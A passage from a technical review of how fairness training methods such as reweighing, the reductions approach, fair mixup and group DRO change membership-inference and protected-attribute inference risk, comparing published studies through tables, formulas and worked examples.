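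The risk rose in 18 of the 20 cells across the five experiments, typically by about two points. The largest rise in the bank data was in the smallest cell, customers under 25 who signed up, rather than in the worst-served cell. These customers make up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 85 people in the training half, and their risk rose from 0.645 to 0.707. The two exceptions were in the COMPAS data, where the risk fell from 0.583 to 0.572 for women who did not reoffend and stayed at 0.643 for women who did.

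The two COMPAS experiments use the same records, grouped by race in one and by sex in the other, so they can be compared directly. The ordinary trees had a larger fairness gap by race (0.128) than by sex (0.095), and the worst-served cell's loss of privacy was also larger by race (0.037 against 0.022). This agrees with the synthetic results.

The Law School data, split by race, showed the largest increase in privacy risk, and Chang and Shokri describe this case in the most detail. The table shows how the results for students who failed change as the tolerance tightens.

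| Tolerance | Non-white: training / test accuracy | Non-white: risk | White: training / test accuracy | White: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.1% / 28.6% | 0.726 | 43.4% / 10.8% | 0.711 |
| 0.1 | 64.7% / 26.8% | 0.744 | 49.7% / 10.9% | 0.777 |
| 0.01 | 55.6% / 23.7% | 0.743 | 53.8% / 10.9% | 0.810 |
| 0.001 | 54.5% / 23.3% | 0.745 | 54.3% / 11.8% | 0.818 |

As the constraint tightened, the trees' accuracy on white students who failed rose by 11 points on the training data but only one point on the test data. The gap between white and non-white students on the test data shrank from 17.8 points to 11.5, mostly because the trees got worse at predicting failure among non-white students. Even the loosest constraint accounted for about 60% of the increase in white students' risk.

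These trees were badly overfitted before anyone added a constraint. About 95% of the students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone is more accurate than using the fair trees, which were right on 93.5% of the test data. The largest loss of privacy in the paper therefore comes from a model that no one should want to use, although a careless developer could easily train one.

### Tree depth

Chang and Shokri repeated the Law School experiment with trees of other depths. A tree of depth 5 sorts people into at most 32 final groups, called leaves, and each extra level can double that number.

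| Maximum depth | Most leaves possible | Risk, non-white students who failed | Risk, white students who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.585 → 0.574 | 0.561 → 0.583 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.711 → 0.818 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.815 → 0.879 | 0.874 → 0.955 |

The training half has about 8,300 students. A tree with 32 leaves has an average of 260 students per leaf, and a leaf of that size gives little information about any one student. A tree of depth 15 can have more leaves than there are students, so it can put many of the few hundred who failed in leaves of their own.

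The shallow trees met the constraint by predicting that most of the students who failed would pass. Among students who failed, test accuracy dropped from 33.4% to 13.3% for non-white students and rose from 9.2% to 13.1% for white students. The privacy risk for the non-white students fell slightly. Neural networks behaved similarly in the 2020 version of the paper, which averages ten runs. On the bank data, the fair networks predicted that almost nobody would sign up, and their accuracy on customers who did sign up fell from about 50% to about 6%. No cell's privacy risk changed by more than 0.001. On the Law School data, the networks kept some ability to fit the small cells, and the privacy risk rose by about 0.04 for white students who failed when groups were defined by race, and for men who failed when groups were defined by sex.

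Tree depth affected risk more than the fairness constraint did. For white students who failed, going from depth 5 to depth 15 raised the ordinary trees' risk by 0.313, roughly three times what the constraint added at any depth. Developers can limit depth before training. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) ran the likelihood ratio attack on many kinds of tree model, with 100 shadow models for each target. They found that settings rank in the same order of risk across data sets, and that riskier settings were not more accurate. They also compare a tree to a published statistical table, since both divide people into cells. Statistical offices already refuse to publish tables with too few people in a cell, and a minimum leaf size works the same way for trees. However, Preen and Smith stress that passing such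 checks does not show that a model is safe.

### How much of the leakage comes from the mixture

Memorisation caused by the fairness constraint explains the synthetic results well, but the tree results may have a second cause. The fair model is a mixture of many trees, while the baseline was apparently a single tree. A mixture can reveal more about the training data than any tree in it, even when no tree fits the data more closely than the baseline does.

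Suppose 54% of the trees in a mixture classify each member of a cell correctly, and 12% classify each non-member correctly. These figures are close to the fair trees' accuracies for white students who failed. Someone who sees one random tree's decision can guess "member" whenever it is correct, and will succeed 71% of the time. Someone who sees the average over all the trees gets 0.54 for every member and 0.12 for every non-member, and so can always tell them apart. Real people in a cell differ, so the separation would be less clean, but averaging still removes the randomness of drawing a single tree.

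Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, found this effect in neural networks trained without any fairness constraint. They trained up to ten networks on the same data from different random starting points and averaged their confidence. More of the networks were right about a member than about a non-member, so the average confidence was visibly higher for members, and membership inference attacks became more successful. This sometimes happened even when averaging narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

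For some of the law students, too, the difference between training and test accuracy narrowed while the privacy risk rose. The table compares two measures of this risk for trees of depth 10. One is the success rate of guessing "member" whenever the model is right, which depends only on the difference between training and test accuracy. The other is the risk that Chang and Shokri measured with loss thresholds.

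| Law School cell | Risk from accuracy alone | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white, failed | 0.708 → 0.656 | 0.726 → 0.745 |
| White, failed | 0.663 → 0.713 | 0.711 → 0.818 |
| Non-white, passed | 0.534 → 0.528 | 0.541 → 0.555 |
| White, passed | 0.506 → 0.508 | 0.510 → 0.515 |

The constraint reduced overfitting by this measure for non-white students, both those who passed and those who failed, but their measured risk rose. For white students who failed, closer fitting accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.107 increase. In the fair model, the loss must have carried extra information about membership, and averaging over many trees is a plausible source.

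The Law School experiment on sex supports the same conclusion. The ordinary trees' fairness gap between men and women was only 0.031, so the constraint had little to correct, but the risk still rose by 0.064 for men who failed and by 0.053 for women who failed. Chang and Shokri suggest that the trees memorised these men because there were so few of them. That may be right, but replacing one tree with a mixture could raise the risk for both groups by nearly the same amount, whereas a constraint that makes trees fit one group more closely at the other's expense should not.

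The synthetic results fit this reading less well. In the first table, accuracy alone would raise the risk for minority negatives by 0.089, more than the measured 0.049, so the mixture isn't needed to explain the increase. The networks with the equal opportunity constraint also came from the reductions approach, and their risk didn't rise. Networks with two inputs may change less from round to round than trees do. Rezaei and colleagues found that averaging barely affected privacy on the Adult census data, where their networks seldom disagreed. A small change in the weights on training examples, by contrast, can change a decision tree from the root down.

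Random forests provide another partial check, because a forest already averages many trees and further mixing affects it less. In later tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, the reductions approach lowered the privacy risk of forests but did poorly with single trees and neural networks. The mixture reading predicts the result for forests and trees, but the result for neural networks is harder to explain. The forests in that study also had different depth limits from the trees.

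The final version of Chang and Shokri's paper lists the fair trees as more accurate than the ordinary trees on all five tasks, for example 64.0% against 60.1% on COMPAS by race, but this gap is not reliable evidence of the mixture. Averaging trees often improves accuracy, but the listed figures for the ordinary trees are probably a mistake or belong to a different baseline. On Law School, the paper lists their test accuracy as 92.2%, while its results for each cell, weighted by size, give 93.8%, and the 2020 version has 93.7%. The ordinary and fair trees were probably about equally accurate.

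If the mixture causes part of the leakage, the damage depends on how the owner deploys the model. An outsider who gets a single yes-or-no decision about each person cannot see the mixture's average. By the accuracy rule, non-white students who failed would then be safer under the fair trees (0.656) than under the ordinary ones (0.708), while white students who failed would still be more exposed under the fair trees. If the system draws a new tree for each query, an outsider could estimate the average by querying repeatedly.

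All of this is an inference from published tables, and a fairly small experiment could test it. A researcher would train a second baseline without the fairness constraint, using a mixture of as many trees as the fair model contains and making small random changes to the weights. If that mixture raised the risk for law students as much as the fair model did, the constraint would not be the cause.

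## Reweighing and other fairness methods in later privacy tests

Reweighing trains a single model, so it cannot leak through a mixture of models as the reductions approach may. It can still give a few people large weights, which may lead a flexible model to memorise their data. Suleymanov and colleagues appear to be the only ones to have tested Kamiran and Calders' reweighing for membership leakage cell by cell. Other teams have tested related methods on photographs and text, and their results at first seem contradictory.

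### How much one person changes a reweighed model

A membership attack works when a model's output for a person depends on whether that person was in the training data. Suleymanov and colleagues estimate this dependence with influence functions, a standard approximation in statistics. For a model with smooth parameters, such as logistic regression, leaving one person out of n changes that person's score by about

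Δ ≈ (1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the person's loss, which measures how strongly their record pushes on the parameters. H is the curvature of the average loss, and the higher it is, the less a given push moves the parameters. The term ∇s converts a change in the parameters into a change in the score.

If a group's records occupy their own region of the feature space, the other records add almost no curvature there. H then shrinks in proportion to the group's share of the data, n_g/n, and Δ becomes proportional to 1/n_g. One person in a group of 50 therefore has about 20 times as much influence as one person in a group of 1,000.

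Reweighing multiplies the person's push by their weight, but it also changes the curvature, and Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the net effect depends on the balance between the two. The earlier example of ten job applicants is simple enough to work out in full. Employers accepted two of the five women, and the model sees only sex. Leaving one accepted woman out of the data has these effects on the model's confidence that she would be accepted:

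| | Confidence with her in the data | Confidence without her | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weights fixed at their original values | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Weights recomputed without her | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The last row matches a real audit, which recomputes the weights for every shadow model. Reweighing protects her here because it makes the model predict the overall acceptance rate for every applicant, and that rate depends on ten people instead of five. It doesn't protect the one rejected man, because without him there are no rejected men left to weight, and the model predicts that every man will be accepted, however the others are weighted.

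Real models have more inputs and can single people out, so the protection will usually be weaker. Suleymanov and colleagues give a more general reason to expect some protection. Reweighing tends to raise the model's confidence on the cells it weights more heavily, and a confident, correct prediction has a small gradient, so the person's record has less influence on the model. But this holds only if the model would also be confident without that record. If the model memorised the record, the gradient is also small, but leaving the record out could change the prediction a great deal. The derivation also doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no smooth parameters.

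### Reweighing on trees and neural networks

Suleymanov and colleagues used six real data sets and a rebuilt version of Chang and Shokri's synthetic data. The real sets range in size from German Credit (1,000 people) to Bank Marketing (30,448), and include MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with 15,830 people and 138 features. They trained decision trees, random forests and small neural networks with and without each fairness method. They attacked the models with their cell-level version of LiRA and two attacks that choose a separate loss threshold for each cell.

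Reweighing slightly lowered privacy risk for single trees and neural networks. Suleymanov and colleagues call the improvement modest but stable, and they show the risks in charts without exact values. They include reweighing in their recommendation for developers who put privacy first, as a conservative choice among the fairness methods.

How much reweighing changed the models matters here, because weights that change nothing cannot expose anyone. The published test accuracies for each cell make this possible to check. For the single trees, the accuracies from the LiRA experiment give these equalised-odds gaps:

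| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary tree | Reweighing | Reductions approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Bank, age | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| MEPS, race | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Reweighing aims at demographic parity, so it need not shrink these gaps. On the synthetic data, however, it barely changed demographic parity either, cutting that gap from 0.42 to 0.37. The smallest cell makes up 2% of those records and gets a weight of 4.2, but a tree of depth 10 has enough leaves to fit most of the training records whatever their weights. The reduction was larger in an experiment with one of the threshold attacks, which needs part of the data for itself and so leaves fewer records for training. There, the same weights cut the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.16.

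COMPAS and MEPS are better evidence, since reweighing did narrow the gap there. On COMPAS, though, ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants give weights between 0.88 and 1.18, too close to 1 to make a tree fit individual records. Where the experiment did have large weights, they hardly changed the tree's predictions. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a flexible model responds strongly to large weights on a few people.

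On the bank data, reweighing cut test accuracy from 50% to 34% for customers under 25 who signed up for a deposit. A drop is expected if young customers sign up more often than older ones, because reweighing then gives their sign-ups a weight below 1. The lower weight should also make the tree fit these customers less closely, so any gain in their privacy would come from less accurate predictions for them.

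Suleymanov and colleagues found that, across all the methods, overall accuracy usually changed by no more than one to three points, while accuracy in single cells changed by up to 33.

### Forests, post-processing and small cells in the same test

The reductions approach helped forests but not single trees or neural networks, a difference Suleymanov and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the model. On the Bank and MEPS data, risk was lowest for neural networks, higher for single trees and highest for forests.

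Depth probably explains much of that order. Single trees had a maximum depth of 10, but the forests could grow to half the number of features, which is 29 levels for Bank and 69 for MEPS. A cap of 69 levels hardly restricts a tree trained on fewer than 16,000 people. The neural networks used early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the training data too closely.

The reductions approach may protect deep forests for a reason unrelated to fairness. An ordinary forest reports roughly the share of its trees that favour each label. A member of the training set might get a share of 0.95 and a similar non-member 0.75, and an attacker can use the difference. The reductions approach mixes yes-or-no decisions, so both people get a "yes" and the difference disappears, even if the fairness constraint changes nothing. In Kenfack and colleagues' test, the same loss of detail made the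 mixture worse at ranking people.

A single tree has less detail to lose, and averaging several trees can add information. The early-stopped networks already leaked little, so they had little to gain. This is only a hypothesis, but it is easy to test by attacking an ordinary forest using only its yes-or-no decisions. If its risk falls as far as the fair forest's did, the fairness constraint did not cause the drop.

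The experiment also included calibrated equalised odds, a post-processing method that adjusts the model's probabilities for each group. It brought privacy risk close to 0.5 throughout. On the synthetic data with single trees, it did so by giving nearly everyone a positive prediction, which was correct for 95% of people with a positive label and 5% of people with a negative label, in both groups. Such predictions give almost no information to an outsider or to the model's owner. Accuracy, weighted by the size of each combination of group and label, fell from 87% to 57%, so the claim in the paper's discussion that every method kept overall accuracy within three points does not hold for this one.

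The smallest cells were the most exposed in every model and data set, whatever the fairness method. The influence argument predicts this, but part of the pattern may come from the attacks, since both threshold attacks have the small-cell bias that Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated. Suleymanov and colleagues averaged 20 runs and checked LiRA against the threshold attacks, but neither step rules out this bias. Averaging reduces only random variation, and the threshold attacks share the bias.

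### Fair training on face photographs

In *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that fairness training made membership inference harder. They trained neural networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to recognise whether a person is smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The training data was skewed nine to one between groups, so the ordinary network learned to associate gender with smiling. For the fair network, they mainly used fair mixup, which blends examples from different groups during training.

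| CelebA | Ordinary network | Fair network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Disparity in equalised odds | 21.7 | 5.6 |
| Attack accuracy | 59.8% | 53.2% |
| Attack AUC | 62.8% | 54.8% |

The attack is a neural network that learns to recognise members from the classifier's scores. It became less accurate because fairness training lowered the classifier's confidence on most of its training examples while leaving its confidence on new examples much the same, so the two sets of scores overlapped more. (The paper's introduction has members' scores rising instead, which fits neither the higher training losses in its plots nor the weaker attacks in its tables.)

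The fair network was also almost three points more accurate on new photographs. Blending examples is a common way to reduce overfitting, so the privacy gain may have come from better generalisation rather than from equal treatment. Comparing the fair network with an ordinary one trained with the same kind of blending, but without regard to group, would show which explanation is right.

LiRA, a second kind of attack, gave weaker results in the same direction. Its accuracy on CelebA fell from 51.5% to 50.8%, and the share of members it found at a very low false positive rate fell from 0.6% to 0.2%.

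Tian and colleagues compared fair mixup with reweighting, sampling, adversarial and constraint-based methods across six data sets, 32 settings and more than 160 models. They report that all the results support their conclusions, so reweighting fit the general pattern. But the example of reweighting they cite is a 2022 method, not Kamiran and Calders' formula, and the effect of weights often fades in image networks, so the result is weak evidence about reweighing a decision tree on bank records.

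The drop in attack accuracy also varied between data sets. On FairFace, another collection of face photographs, fair training cut the disparity in equalised odds from 22.2 to 3.9 but lowered attack accuracy only from 63.6% to 63.3%.

### Comparing a model with its fairer replacement

When an organisation makes a classifier fairer, it is often replacing one already in use. An outsider who saved the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's. Tian and colleagues call this a fairness discrepancy attack and point out that an attacker could trigger the update by complaining about bias.

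Suppose the old network has confidence 0.85 in the true labels of two people, and the new one has 0.75 for the first and 0.85 for the second. Fairness training mostly lowers confidence on training examples, so the drop suggests that the first person is the likelier member. A loss threshold applied to the new network alone would instead identify the second.

Tian and colleagues trained an attack on the scores from both networks, with these accuracies:

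| Photographs | Old network only | Fair network only | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

On CelebA, attacking both networks together adds 7.4 points compared with attacking the fair network alone. But an attacker who has both networks' answers could also attack the old network alone, and compared with that, adding the fair network gains only 0.8 points on CelebA, 1.7 on UTKFace and 1.6 on FairFace. Most of the leak therefore came from the old network, and replacing it does not delete answers that people have already saved.

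The comparison helped more with confident guesses. At a very low false positive rate, the attack on the old network's scores found no members in any of the three data sets, while the combined attack found 0.2% to 0.3% of members.

The same risk applies in principle to reweighing, because a reweighed model usually replaces an ordinary one trained on the same records. In a logistic regression that includes the protected attribute, reweighing mostly shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount, whether or not they were in the training data. Comparing the two models therefore reveals the weights but very little about membership. In a deep tree, changing the weights can rearrange the leaves, so predictions may change differently for people in the training data than for people outside it. Nobody seems to have measured this for reweighing.

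The reductions approach trains up to dozens of models on the same records. An outsider who can obtain the predictions of each model in the mixture could compare many versions instead of just two.

### Training for the worst-served cell

Improving a model's performance on a cell where it does badly does not necessarily make the people in that cell harder to identify. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) studied data in which an irrelevant feature usually appears with a particular label. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Each combination of label and background corresponds to a cell in fair classification, with the background in place of the protected attribute. A network that relies on the background does badly on the rare combinations, one of which had a test accuracy of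 34.4%, against 81.1% overall.

They started from networks already trained on other data, a ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further on each task. They ran LiRA with 16 or 32 shadow models, depending on the data set. They then compared ordinary training with two methods that help the worst-served cell:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss of whichever cell currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss.
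- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network and then retrains only its last layer. In spite of the name, it does not use Kamiran and Calders' weights.

The table gives the share of members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for the other datasets. The rare cells in Waterbirds have too few images to measure results at a lower false positive rate.

| Data | Common cell, ordinary training | Rare cell, ordinary training | Rare cell, DRO | Rare cell, DFR |
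|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.12% | 30.91% | 31.06% | 33.20% |
| CelebA | 0.27% | 4.61% | 4.56% | 4.77% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 5.88% | 8.26% | 9.08% | 7.78% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.10% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 0.32% |

In the common cells of Waterbirds and CivilComments, LiRA flagged members about as often as non-members. It found ten times as many members in the rare Waterbirds cell. Both methods made the networks more accurate on the worst cells and reduced the gap between training and test accuracy there, but neither consistently reduced the leakage. Differences in the rates between methods were mostly within the variation between runs.

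Zhang and colleagues examined memorisation as a possible cause, scoring it from 0 to 1 for each example. DFR left the scores nearly the same, as expected, since it leaves most of the network unchanged. DRO left scores similar in common cells and raised them in rare ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can stop relying on the background to make its predictions and still memorise individual pictures.

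The attack may have missed some of the effect of DRO. Zhang and colleagues attacked all three kinds of network with shadow models trained in the ordinary way, but a network trained with DRO may treat members and non-members differently from an ordinary one. Since DRO raised memorisation in the rare cells, shadow models trained with DRO might well have revealed more leakage there. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large privacy gain under this attack than against a privacy loss.

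The fifth data set, FMoW, contains satellite images in 62 categories, and its rare group had no extra exposure. Zhang and colleagues then merged the categories into 16 and then 4. Average leakage fell, but in one badly served group LiRA still identified about 6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the gap between groups grew as the task became simpler. Fair classification usually has only two labels, so a low average risk may be an especially poor guide to the risk in its smallest cells.

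The type of network mattered less. Across eight pretrained image networks of similar size, rare cells remained about ten times as exposed as the safest cells, and overall leakage was similar. Surprisingly, the strongest attacks used shadow models with a different design from the network under attack, so an auditor who tries only the matching design may underestimate the risk.

Zhang and colleagues expect other methods that resample or reweight groups to have the same limits, because they see them as variants of DRO and DFR. That is plausible for large networks, but reweighing a small tabular model is different. Its training example weights are fixed before training, depend on label rates instead of losses, and can be below 1 for a cell the model predicts poorly.

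### Comparing people with others in their own group

Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, used separate tests for each group and low false positive rates, both of which matter in an audit. They attacked three fair learning algorithms on Law School, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, the real data sets in Chang and Shokri's study. Standard attacks that use loss thresholds or compare people with a general population underestimated the leakage, especially for protected groups.

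Their own attack compares a person's outputs with those of non-members from the same group. This helps in the two-group example from the section on measurement, where one member of group B had a loss of 0.7. Half of the eight non-members had lower losses, so 0.7 looks unremarkable among all of them. But every non-member in group B had a loss of at least 1.0, so within that group the person stands out as a likely member.

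Purkait and colleagues report that this change to an existing attack detects more members at every false positive rate, including extremely low ones, without more computation or data. Small cells still limit how low a rate can be measured. Chang and Shokri's Law School data has about 225 non-members among the white students who failed, so one false positive in that cell is a rate of about 0.4%.

If a stronger attack raises the measured risk of the ordinary model and the fair model equally, the extra privacy risk attributed to fairness stays the same. But the existence of stronger attacks makes a "no extra risk" finding from a threshold attack weak evidence, particularly for small protected groups.

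### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Fairness methods | Risk measured for | Effect on membership risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Shokri | Decision trees, small neural networks | Mainly the reductions approach | Each cell | Rose in most cells |
| Tian and colleagues | Image networks | Fair mixup and four other types | Mostly everyone together | Fell, unless the attacker also had the old model |
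| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained image and text networks | DRO and DFR | Each cell | Hardly changed |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Trees, forests, small neural networks | Reweighing, the reductions approach and three others | Each cell | Depended on the model and method |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the same setups are compared. Chang and Shokri found more leakage when they used the reductions approach with decision trees of depth 10 on Bank and COMPAS. The same combination also did poorly in Suleymanov and colleagues' tests. Their favourable results for the reductions approach come from forests, which Chang and Shokri did not test.

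Averaging privacy risk over everyone can hide a large increase in a small cell. In Chang and Shokri's synthetic data, the average risk across the four cells, weighted by size, is 0.524 for the ordinary network and 0.527 for the fair one, although the smallest cell's risk rose by 0.049. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to Tian and colleagues' results, which mainly show that fairness training protected the typical training example. Tian and colleagues' score plots support the objection, since the majority's scores spread out after fairness training while the minority's became more concentrated.

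The studies' baseline models also overfit to different degrees. Chang and Shokri's deep trees could memorise small cells, while early stopping made Suleymanov and colleagues' neural networks less able to memorise individuals. Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained network, removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. A fairness method tested on such a model may look harmless to privacy because the model could memorise little to begin with.

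Fairness methods also differ in what they require of the model. A tight constraint on training error rates can reward memorising a few people in a small cell. Fair mixup discourages the network from treating each photograph separately, and DFR leaves most of the network unchanged. Post-processing can hide training-set membership by discarding useful information. There is no reason to expect these methods to affect privacy in the same way, so a result for one is poor evidence about another.

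Attack strength is harder to account for. A threshold attack can miss people who would be exposed if they were compared with their own group, which makes a fairness method look safer than it is. Best-threshold tests have the opposite bias in very small cells, where they can suggest a leak that doesn't exist.

### How little is known about reweighing alone

There is little direct evidence that reweighing is safe for privacy. It comes mainly from one study on tabular data, which found small reductions in risk for single trees and neural networks. The cell accuracies published with the study suggest that the largest weights had little effect on the trees in one experiment. Tests on image networks trained with other weighting schemes provide indirect evidence, but they differ from tests of reweighing in the weights, the models or both.

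Reweighing a shallow model with weights near 1 is unlikely to expose anyone much, because the model has little capacity to memorise and the weights add little pressure to do so. The risk is less clear for a deep tree, or a boosted model with many trees, when a cell of a few dozen people has weights of 5 or more. No published test has isolated that case by varying cell size, weight and model depth separately.

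Such a test would take little compute by the standards of this field, because reweighing requires no extra training runs. One computer could easily train 256 shadow models for the ordinary classifier and 256 for the reweighed one if the models are decision trees on tabular data.

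## Leakage of the protected attribute

Attribute inference is used to determine something about a person, here their race or sex, whereas membership inference is used to determine whether they were in the training data. Attribute inference can also work on people the model never trained on. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, give the example of a model that predicts mortgage eligibility. Someone who sees its output for an applicant might infer the applicant's race and then discriminate on that basis.

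### Collecting the attribute

Reweighing and the reductions approach both need the protected attribute of every training example. Reweighing uses it once, to count the examples with each combination of group and label. The reductions approach uses it in every round to measure the gap between groups and set the classification costs. The finished model can make predictions without it, but somebody has to collect it and keep it for as long as training, retraining and audits continue. An employer that never asked applicants about race, for example, would have to start asking.

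The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data, which includes race but not sex, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must meet conditions that include controlling access to the data and later deleting it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so the rules now in force may differ from the 2024 version.

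The training weights need as much protection as the attribute itself. Among the ten job applicants in the earlier example, reweighing gives accepted women a weight of 1.5 and accepted men 0.75, so anyone who obtains the weights and labels can determine each applicant's sex. The reductions approach produces similar weights in every round, and these may be stored in training logs.

Leaving the protected attribute with a separate organisation may not keep it private. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack on this arrangement. The developer sends each candidate model to the organisation that holds the attribute and learns only whether the model is fair. Each answer rules out some ways of dividing the people into groups, and the developer combines the answers to reconstruct the attribute. The reductions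 approach needs more information than these yes-or-no answers, because it uses the size of each fairness violation.

### What one decision reveals

An attacker who sees one yes-or-no decision about a person can try to guess which of two groups the person belongs to. The usual measure of the attacker's success is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups. An attacker who guesses that everyone is white has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even in a town that is 90% white.

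The attacker can ignore the decision, which scores 0.5, or guess one group after a "yes" and the other after a "no". Aalmoes and colleagues proved that the best such rule has a balanced accuracy of exactly

½ × (1 + demographic parity gap).

In ProPublica's counts, 65.2% of white defendants and 41.2% of Black defendants received a low score. An attacker who guesses "white" after a low score and "Black" after a higher one is right about 65.2% of white defendants and 58.8% of Black defendants, an average of 62.0%. If both groups received low scores at the overall rate of 50.8%, the same rule would be right about 50.8% of white defendants and 49.2% of Black defendants, an average of 50%.

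Under equalised odds, predictions can still reveal information about the protected attribute. Let t be the rate of positive predictions among people with a positive label and f the rate among people with a negative label. Equalised odds makes both rates the same in every group. If a share p of a group has a positive label, the group receives positive predictions at the rate f + (t − f)p. The rates for two groups therefore differ by (t − f) times the difference in p. This gap disappears only if p is the same in both groups or if t equals f, in which case the predictions are unrelated to the label.

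| Predictions | Black defendants scored low | White defendants scored low | Best guess of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual COMPAS scores | 41.2% | 65.2% | 0.620 |
| Demographic parity | 50.8% | 50.8% | 0.500 |
| Equalised odds, at COMPAS's overall error rates | 49.3% | 53.0% | 0.518 |
| Equalised odds, perfect forecast | 48.6% | 60.6% | 0.560 |

Under equalised odds, a more accurate model reveals more about race. In the data sets that Aalmoes and colleagues checked, base rates differed between groups by 0.05 to 0.27, so an attacker who saw a perfect model's predictions could guess the protected attribute with a balanced accuracy of 0.53 to 0.64.

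Fairlearn's default bound of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.02 on the training data, so by the formula the attack's accuracy there is at most 0.51. The gap among new people may be larger. Reweighing sets no cap, because it guarantees parity only in the weighted data. On Suleymanov and colleagues' synthetic data, the reweighed tree's remaining gap of 0.37 would still allow an accuracy of about 0.69, against 0.71 for the ordinary tree.

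### Scores and repeated queries

A classifier can give two groups positive decisions at the same rate and still reveal group membership through its scores. Suppose half of group A has a score of 0.6 and half 0.1, while half of group B has 0.9 and half 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, half of each group receives a positive decision, so a decision reveals nothing about the group. But the four scores are all different, so anyone who sees a person's score can tell which group they belong to. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees scores can do no better than chance at guessing the group only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, which is a much stronger condition than a fairness constraint on decisions.

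As with membership, repeated queries can recover something like scores from the decisions of a randomised classifier. In the example with a tolerance of 0.2, the classifier accepts every man and accepts each woman with probability 0.8. Suppose an attacker can request decisions on a stored application without seeing it. One request lets the attacker guess the applicant's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.6, as the formula predicts. After ten requests, each answered by a freshly drawn classifier, 89% of women and no men have been rejected at least once, so guessing that anyone with a rejection is a woman gives a balanced accuracy of 0.95.

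### Early audits of fair models

An attacker who sees a model's scores usually trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from them, using people whose attribute is already known. Early attacks labelled a person white if the second model gave "white" a probability above 0.5. When 90% of the people are white, nearly every probability is above 0.5, so the attack labels nearly everyone white.

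In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) replaced the fixed threshold with an adaptive one. The attacker tries every threshold on their own data and keeps the one whose true and false positive rates are closest to those of a perfect attack. The table gives balanced accuracies against ordinary models that did not take the attribute as an input.

| Data | Race, fixed threshold | Race, adaptive | Sex, fixed threshold | Sex, adaptive |
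|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| MEPS (medical spending) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Law school | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Credit cards (age in place of race) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Race still leaked when it was removed from the inputs, but including it usually increased the leakage. On COMPAS, the adaptive attack's score for inferring race rose from 0.62 to 0.73 when the model had race as an input.

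A second version of the attack chose its threshold to balance precision and recall, and its published accuracies look much higher, such as 0.83 for race on the census data. That figure is probably plain rather than balanced accuracy. The data was 90% white. The attack labelled 91% of the white people as white, and 90% of the people it labelled white were white. It must therefore have labelled about 91% of the other people as white too, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5.

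Aalmoes and colleagues then used the first version of the attack on models trained for fairness with either the reductions approach or adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second network that tries to guess the group from its outputs. Both methods met the four-fifths rule on all five data sets, with ratios of 0.80 to 0.99 for the reductions approach and 1.00 for adversarial debiasing. Even so, the attack's success varied as they changed the minority's share of the data, with no consistent trend. They published these results in a chart without exact values and concluded that developers could not predict how fairness training would affect attribute privacy.

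The four-fifths rule is a poor guide to this kind of leakage because the leakage depends on the gap between positive prediction rates, not their ratio. Rates of 20% and 16% have a ratio of 0.8 and a gap of 0.04, which gives the attacker a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Rates of 100% and 80% have the same ratio but a gap of 0.2, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

### Agreement between demographic parity and privacy

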